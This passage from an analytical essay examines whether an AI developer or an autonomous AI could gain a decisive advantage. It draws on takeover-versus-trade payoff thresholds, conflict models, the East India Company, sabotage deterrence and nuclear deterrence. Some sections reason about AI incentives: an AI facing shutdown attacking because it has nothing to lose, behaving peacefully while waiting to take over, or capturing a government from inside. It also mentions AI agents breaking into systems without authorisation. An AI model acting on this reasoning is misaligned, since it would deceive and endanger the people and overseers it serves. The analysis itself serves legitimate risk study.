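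The next day Yudkowsky replied that having the option to take over is different from using it, and that some possible agents would leave everyone else free to live as they liked. He preferred a future with one highest authority, which could be a world government or a constitutional system under majority control, because many independent powers would waste enormous resources defending themselves against one another.

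Hanson agreed that people might want such an authority if they could choose the kind, but he worried that creating one might take a war. He also pointed out that an AI project could cause a serious conflict just by announcing that its AI would take over the world, even if no AI could easily do so. This point is the strongest part of his case because it holds in all three landscapes.

### When taking over beats trade

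Yudkowsky's payoffs are for an AI that has already gained a decisive advantage, so they leave out the possibility of failure. An agent that isn't sure of winning has to consider what would happen if it lost. If trade is worth T, a successful takeover S and a failed one F, taking over has the higher expected value when the chance of success p satisfies:

p > (T − F) / (S − F)

If failure is worth 0, Yudkowsky's numbers give a threshold of 10/1,000, or 1%. An agent that would lose only its income from trade by failing should therefore attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. The threshold rises quickly if failure is worse than that, or if the agent would get less value from having a hundred times the resources.

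| Assumption | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Failure is worth 0 | 1% |
| Failure is worth −100 | 10% |
| Failure is worth −1,000 | 50.5% |
| Failure is worth −10,000 | 91% |
| Value grows with the square root of resources, and failure leaves nothing | 10% |
| Each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same, and failure leaves 1 unit | 33% |
| The agent has no use for more than 20 units, and failure leaves nothing | 50% |

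The last three rows treat 10 and 1,000 as amounts of resources, but Yudkowsky's numbers are utilons, which already measure how much the agent values each outcome. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to doubt that the second number is a hundred times the first for every agent, not evidence of a mistake in his reasoning. The ratio is probably much smaller for a person who is already rich. It might be far larger for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, one of Yudkowsky's examples, because the last tonne of steel is as useful to it as the first.

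If the leader depends on other people's chips and machines, trade might be worth 300 instead of 10, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 30%. This is one way the interdependence Hanson hoped for would help keep the peace.

But the leader's fears can lower the threshold. Suppose a government believes that if it keeps trading, a rival will conquer it later. Peace is then worth no more to it than defeat (T = F), so any chance of success is enough to justify trying to take control. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy can therefore occur even with payoffs like Yudkowsky's, because fear makes trade look worthless.

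An autonomous AI leader could be in the same position if its owners planned to shut it down or replace it. It would lose nothing by trying and failing, unless people had given it something worth keeping. The managers of a selling developer have much more to lose, including their freedom, and most of them would get little personal benefit from owning a hundred times as much. So the 1% figure is a poor guide to how a company will behave, though a company with an unusually ambitious owner could be an exception.

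An agent can also trade now and take over later. If its chance of success is 5% today and will be 60% in a year, an attempt today is worth 50 and waiting is worth 600, plus whatever it earns from trade in the meantime. Others could infer very little from its peaceful behaviour during the wait about what it will do afterwards. A leader that expects its lead to shrink instead has an incentive to act before the chance is gone.

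### What OpenAI sold and withheld in 2026

AI companies already decide which customers to serve and which capabilities to withhold. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, on 12 November and would not provide future models, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it acted because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that the admission concerned distillation.

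The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision also had a commercial effect, because it turned access to models into a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The two explanations are compatible, and both involve only a dispute between companies that sell competing products.

Refusing to sell gave OpenAI little power over Cursor, because Cursor and its users had alternatives. Cursor's chief executive said that only 5% of its customers used OpenAI's models, according to Engadget. Anthropic offered Cursor more computing power for Claude, and developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

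OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access at the deadline and signed a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, will now get Astra too, and that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares. If so, OpenAI's need for customers limited what it could do to a rival, as it would for an ordinary company.

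OpenAI itself used an unreleased model to work on mathematics problems and gave away the results, publishing 722 manuscripts on 6 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and was working to release it responsibly, but gave no date. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) still described the model as unreleased on 31 October.

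OpenAI said it aimed to advance human knowledge and help mathematics progress, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). It had also taken advice from an independent group of experts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them.

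An earlier release suggests that keeping a model back can be a step toward selling it. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as calling Astra its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the results as part of the company's testing of models during development. Astra was out by the time Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) appeared on 8 September. While a developer holds a model back, rivals can't distil it, though the published results show them what it can do.

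A proof is close to a pure case of direct use, since it is true whether or not anyone buys it. But OpenAI still benefited from having readers. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because one proof contained a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Only about 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs. In other sciences, a developer would depend more on outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* mentions that OpenAI plans to keep testing its best models on scientific problems. If one of these models designed a drug, the company would need laboratories and patients to test it, and then buyers.

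Hacking needs less cooperation from others than selling does. In September OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers because it judged that the model had crossed the critical threshold for cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. The restriction is meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI wants to use those capabilities against anyone. But it limits only customers. Whoever holds such a system can use it against people who never agreed to a deal, and being free to buy elsewhere doesn't protect them.

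## Coercing rivals

A firm that loses a sale still has its factory and staff and can compete for the next one. If the winner could destroy the factory, or seize it and run it, one defeat might end the contest. Courts and police prevent this in nearly all the cases people cite when they compare AI with business. One can judge how a lead would develop without them by using economic models of conflict and the history of the few companies that had armies.

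### A formula for struggles over resources

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied anarchy, by which he meant any situation where participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples in *Anarchy and its breakdown* (2009) range from gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago to elephant seals fighting over females.

Hirshleifer analysed such struggles with a contest function, a formula that turns the resources two sides put into a struggle into each side's share of the prize. The standard one, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took from the economist Gordon Tullock, makes the shares depend on the ratio of the forces, raised to a power m:

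p1 / p2 = (F1 / F2)^m

Here F1 and F2 are the two sides' forces, and p1 and p2 are their shares, which add up to 1. p1 can also mean the first side's chance of winning everything. The exponent m measures how decisive superior force is. With forces at 1.2 to 1, the stronger side gets 54.5% if m is 1 and 86% if m is 10. As m approaches zero, the outcome becomes a lottery in which the forces don't matter, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win (Jia and Skaperdas 2011, *Technologies of Conflict*).

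A single round of this looks much like competition for customers, but the two differ once each side's winnings become its forces for the next round. The table gives the stronger side's share when the forces start at a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forces at the start | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| After round 1 | 52.3% | 54.5% | 59% | 86% |
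| After round 2 | 51.1% | 54.5% | 67% | Over 99.99% |
| After round 3 | 50.6% | 54.5% | 81% | Over 99.99% |
| After round 4 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 95% | Over 99.99% |

When m = 2, each round squares the ratio of forces, so a ratio of 1.2 grows to 1.44, 2.07, 4.3 and then 18.5 over four rounds. When m = 1 the ratio stays the same, and when m is below 1 it shrinks toward 1.

In Hirshleifer's own model, each side also had to choose how much to produce and how much to fight. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. The income condition could matter a lot in AI, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a follower left with 5% of the resources might not be able to train one. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology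 of Conflict*, concluded that success makes further success more likely, so one side will probably come to dominate in the long run unless m is fairly low.

### What the loser keeps

A market can be just as decisive in a single round. If every customer buys the slightly better product, m is very high and the leader makes nearly all the sales. But the loser loses only those sales and keeps the assets it already has.

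Suppose m = 2 again, but each side keeps three quarters of its forces whatever happens, so they fight only over the remaining quarter. After four rounds, the leader's share rises from 54.5% to 61%, instead of to 95%, and it takes 16 rounds to reach 95%. Protecting the loser's assets therefore slows the leader's rise without stopping it. In the extra rounds, the follower could copy the leader's methods or find new investors, which the formula leaves out. A leader that can seize its rivals' assets, like the AI Yudkowsky imagined, takes away most of that time.

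The formula may be too harsh on the loser. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper proposed an alternative in which the shares depend on the difference between the forces instead of their ratio:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(F2 − F1)))

The constant k determines how much a given difference matters. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited a battle under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference version suits a conflict where the loser can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. The weaker side can then keep something even if it doesn't fight.

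In his example, k is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400, and the other values it at 100. The first side spends about 66 on its forces and takes 93% of the prize. Fighting back would cost the other side more than it could gain, so it spends nothing and keeps the remaining 7%. The first side has coerced it without a battle. If both sides value the prize at 100, neither arms and they divide it equally. This kind of peace is impossible in the ratio version, where even a tiny force would take everything from an unarmed side.

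But the difference version can be worse for a follower if both sides are growing. With forces of 12 and 10 and the same k, the stronger side gets 52%. If both forces grow tenfold, to 120 and 100, it gets 69%, whereas its share under the ratio version stays the same. So if AI greatly strengthened both sides, the leader might gain a larger share even if its proportional lead didn't grow.

Nobody knows which version would describe a conflict between AI powers, or what m or k would be. Jia and Skaperdas report that few researchers have tried to estimate these functions even for ordinary warfare. The main data on individual battles cover 1600 to 1989, and most of those battles lasted a day or less. The formulas can't predict how large a lead would be enough, though they can show why the size of a lead might matter more in a conflict than in a market.

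### A company with an army

The English East India Company shows what a firm could do when it was free to use force. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, where its competitors were armed. In 1623, officials of the Dutch East India Company on the island of Ambon tortured and executed ten of the English company's men. The English largely gave up the spice trade in that region and concentrated on India, so they still had somewhere to trade after this defeat.

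For a long time, force didn't get the company much in India either. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire over trading terms. It lost, and by 1690 it had to apologise to the emperor and pay a fine to regain its privileges.

By the 1750s the empire had broken up into rival states. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the company's troops against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal, and won at the battle of Plassey. He had to fight only part of that army, because he had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, who held back his men. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. The company then put Mir Jafar on the throne, and he paid it handsomely.

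In 1764 the company defeated a former ruler of Bengal, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor together. The next year, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two other provinces, which made it a ruler as well as a trader. The company used Indian taxes to hire more soldiers and to buy the goods it shipped to Britain, which it had previously bought largely with silver. Its regular troops grew from about 3,000 in 1750 to 67,000 in 1778. Each conquest helped to pay for the next, much as in the table when m is above 1. The company had gained nothing comparable from its previous century and a half of trading.

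The East India Company had the British state's help in Bengal. A Royal Navy squadron took part in the campaign, and soldiers of the king's army fought at Plassey. The company also won only after its main opponent had fallen apart. Its victory is therefore a doubtful precedent for an AI developer trying to overpower a strong state without another state's help.

The East India Company remained dependent on Britain even when it ruled Bengal. In 1772, after costly wars and a terrible famine in Bengal, it ran short of money and had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board, and another in 1833 made it stop trading. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British state took over its territory and army. The government never had to fight the company, because its directors, its shareholders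 and the charter that gave it its powers were all in London.

A developer that sells AI is in a similar position with its own government. Even if it could overpower a weaker country, the authorities at home could still arrest its managers. But this wouldn't necessarily help the weaker country. The British state took 27 years after Plassey to put the East India Company's political affairs under its supervision, and Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947.

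### A market without courts

The absence of courts doesn't always lead to a violent monopoly. In his 1983 book *Disorganized Crime*, the economist Peter Reuter examined illegal betting and loan-sharking in New York. He found many small operators and little evidence that anyone controlled them, although people commonly assumed that the Mafia ran these businesses. The Mafia did often settle disputes, which was useful to bookmakers who couldn't sue one another.

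Reuter's explanation was that illegality keeps a business small. Every employee is a possible witness, so an owner hires few people and tells them little. Outsiders are reluctant to lend to a business that the police could close the next day. Owners also have reason to avoid violence, because it attracts the police. In terms of the contest function, a bookmaker who won customers had trouble turning that gain into force.

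These bookmakers had no courts to protect them, and the state wanted to arrest them all. Reuter's findings are therefore most relevant to an autonomous AI leader in hiding. The more computers it took over and the more money it moved, the easier it would be to find. It would have less trouble with witnesses, since its workers would be copies of itself, but it would still depend on people who could report it. We can learn little from Reuter's findings about a state-run project, which has no police above it.

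### What rivals can do to the leader

A leader that can use force without legal restraint usually has rivals that can do the same. The weaker ones can join together, which helps them most when superior force is most decisive. Jia and Skaperdas extend the contest function to any number of sides by dividing each side's force, raised to the power m, by the total for all sides. Under this formula, if m = 2, a leader with 2 units of force facing four rivals with 1 unit each gets half of the prize when the rivals fight separately but only a fifth when they pool their forces. If m = 1, which makes superior force less decisive, the leader gets a third either way.

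Keeping a coalition together is harder than forming one. In 1780 three Indian powers, Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas, allied against the East India Company. The Company made peace with Hyderabad and then with the Marathas, and in 1790 both joined it in a war against Mysore. An AI leader could likewise offer some of its rivals access to its technology if they abandoned the others.

Rivals can also try to damage the leader's systems. Hausken (2016) reports a finding from the economics of contests that more capable competitors attract more sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. *Seeking stability in the competition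 for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains that, under this proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded.

Even a follower whose AI is years behind may be able to sabotage the leader by damaging the power supply to its largest data centres, which are hard to hide and impossible to move. But MAIM works only if rivals can tell that a bid for dominance is under way. If the decisive progress comes from better algorithms running on computers the leader already has, rivals may notice nothing unusual until it is too late, or they may attack an ordinary project by mistake.

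*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. But even a restrained leader can't easily prove that it won't use its advantage later, and a frightened rival may still attack first.

A RAND proposal relies less on promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is itself a serious danger to the United States. People race because they expect that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The paper advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy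 aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missiles on submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so a government no longer had to fire first for fear of losing them. If a country's data centres and armed forces could withstand whatever a leader's new AI might do to them, the country could tolerate being second for a while. In the contest function, resilience increases what the loser keeps. Whether a country can become resilient enough depends on how quickly the attacks improve, since replacing vulnerable equipment may take years. It would also be too expensive for many smaller countries.

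### Attack, defence and the need to rebuild

The same force may count for more or less depending on whether it is attacking or defending. Jia and Skaperdas note that the defender usually has the advantage. At m = 2, an attacker with twice the defender's force has an 80% chance of winning. If the formula also weights the defender's term four times as heavily as the attacker's, that chance falls to 50%.

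Sotala thinks AI could shift the advantage to the attacker. A defender has to stop every attack, because a single success can be enough for the attacker. A fairly small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might then give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, even if it wasn't much better than people at anything else. An AI that didn't care about human lives could use cruder methods than one that did, so it would need less ability to win.

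Sotala also describes how such an AI would be held back by its dependence on people and their economy. If it runs on electricity from power plants that people operate, it can't kill those people unless it can run the plants itself. It would need weapons that hurt its opponents without hurting the economy it depends on, or the ability to rebuild afterwards. A commenter on his post replied that automation will gradually remove this dependence. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild.

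In 2026 AI agents run by several developers entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. This shows that AI can break into systems, but not that it can dominate. An attacker needs only one weakness to break in, and the owner can then repair it. Domination would require keeping control while the victims, their governments and everyone else who felt threatened fought back. The developers could still stop the agents, and the break-ins didn't give the agents lasting resources for winning later conflicts.

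### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Some rivals an AI leader might want to coerce have nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, about whether AI could make those weapons useless. They argued that even a country with a huge lead in AI can't fully impose its will on a state that can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power to make Russia give way on what matters most to Russia. By the same reasoning, the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's simulations wouldn't be enough on its own to make a nuclear-armed rival give way on such matters.

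Lalwani listed three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders need to order a launch, or shoot down its missiles.

Submarines make the first of these very hard. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might track them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and underwater drones, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Missiles on trucks are an easier target, since AI is already good at recognising objects in satellite images. The defender can counter this cheaply too, for example by using decoys, hanging netting over roads, and moving the missiles at night or under cloud.

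The attacker also needs to be close to perfect. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 0.6%. Even a 90% chance of destroying them all would require about a 99.9% chance for each launcher. The attacker can't rehearse against the real targets, so its leaders would have to rely on an AI's estimate and risk losing their cities if it was wrong.

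Lalwani and Winter-Levy considered an attack on the communications network the most plausible of the three routes. AI can't do much to a command bunker 700 metres underground, but it may be able to disable the digital links between the bunker and the missiles. Here too the attacker can't test its malware on the actual network.

Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, the deterrent will be weak at times. Missile defences are large and take time to build, so other countries would see them coming. But the leader could keep secret a better AI for analysing intelligence it already collects. A clock-time lead of six months might then be enough, if the follower needed a year to notice the danger and respond.

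Even so, a leader may not be able to use a large advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did but didn't use them to disarm the Soviets, partly because American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate such an attack. The United States later lost wars to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Winter-Levy added that armed forces need time to test new technology and change their procedures, even if the technology changes overnight. These restraints come from people and their institutions, so they might not apply to an autonomous AI that held the lead.

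Experts disagree on how much AGI would matter for coercing rivals. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. Lalwani and Winter-Levy make a good case that a nuclear power could resist a state-run project for some time, at least if progress isn't too fast. Their argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. It may also fail against an autonomous AI leader, which has no population to protect, though a threat to destroy its data centres might still deter it unless it had copies elsewhere.

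### Taking control from inside

Paul Christiano explained in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay why he doubted that a company could gain a decisive lead as a major state might. He thought a project with more computing power than the rest of the world combined would already account for so much of the world's spending that it would be more like a coalition of states than a project. He also argued that if a company's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over much of the economy simply by selling its products.

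Kokotajlo doubted that even excellent products could win a company control of the world. He expected governments to tax or nationalise the company, or others to copy it, long before then. Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about coalitions. Kokotajlo conceded that the second to tenth projects could together beat the first, but he noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could also beat the most powerful one together, and they don't usually try. He thought a broad coalition would leak secrets to the leader because it would include so many people, and he expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength. Christiano questioned whether the leader would find spying easier than its rivals would, and whether isolation would protect the leader enough to make up for lost trade.

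Kokotajlo's main answer was a scenario in which a corporation takes over the US government from inside. He argued in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small entities commonly gain control of large ones. He usually imagined the company as already under the control of AI systems it had built or bought. On this view, Christiano's belief that a major state could pull ahead is not reassuring, because a company or an AI that controlled the state would have the state's lead as well as its own.

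A commenter there suggested control of half the world's output as an upper limit on the advantage an AI would need. An AI with more than that could probably win by ordinary military force, so any method that relies on persuasion or on weak points in government should need less. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing estimate of how much less.

The East India Company's history gives some support to both men. In Bengal it won much as Kokotajlo describes, by making a bargain with a general and bankers inside the state, but it also had troops outside the state and the backing of a major power. In Britain, where it had no army to use, it relied on influence. In 1783 it lobbied hard against a bill that would have taken control of it. The bill failed and the ministers who had proposed it lost office, though the king's opposition probably mattered more than the company's. In 1784 the next government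 passed a milder law that still put the company's political affairs under state control.

The company failed in Britain partly because ministers and members of Parliament could see what it wanted and had other sources of information and money. A government that relied on one developer's AI for intelligence reports, cyber defences and daily administration might not have those alternatives. Officials could reduce the danger by using several developers' systems and keeping staff who can do the work without them. A nuclear arsenal would not help, because a government can't deter a takeover it hasn't noticed, and whoever controls the government also controls the arsenal.
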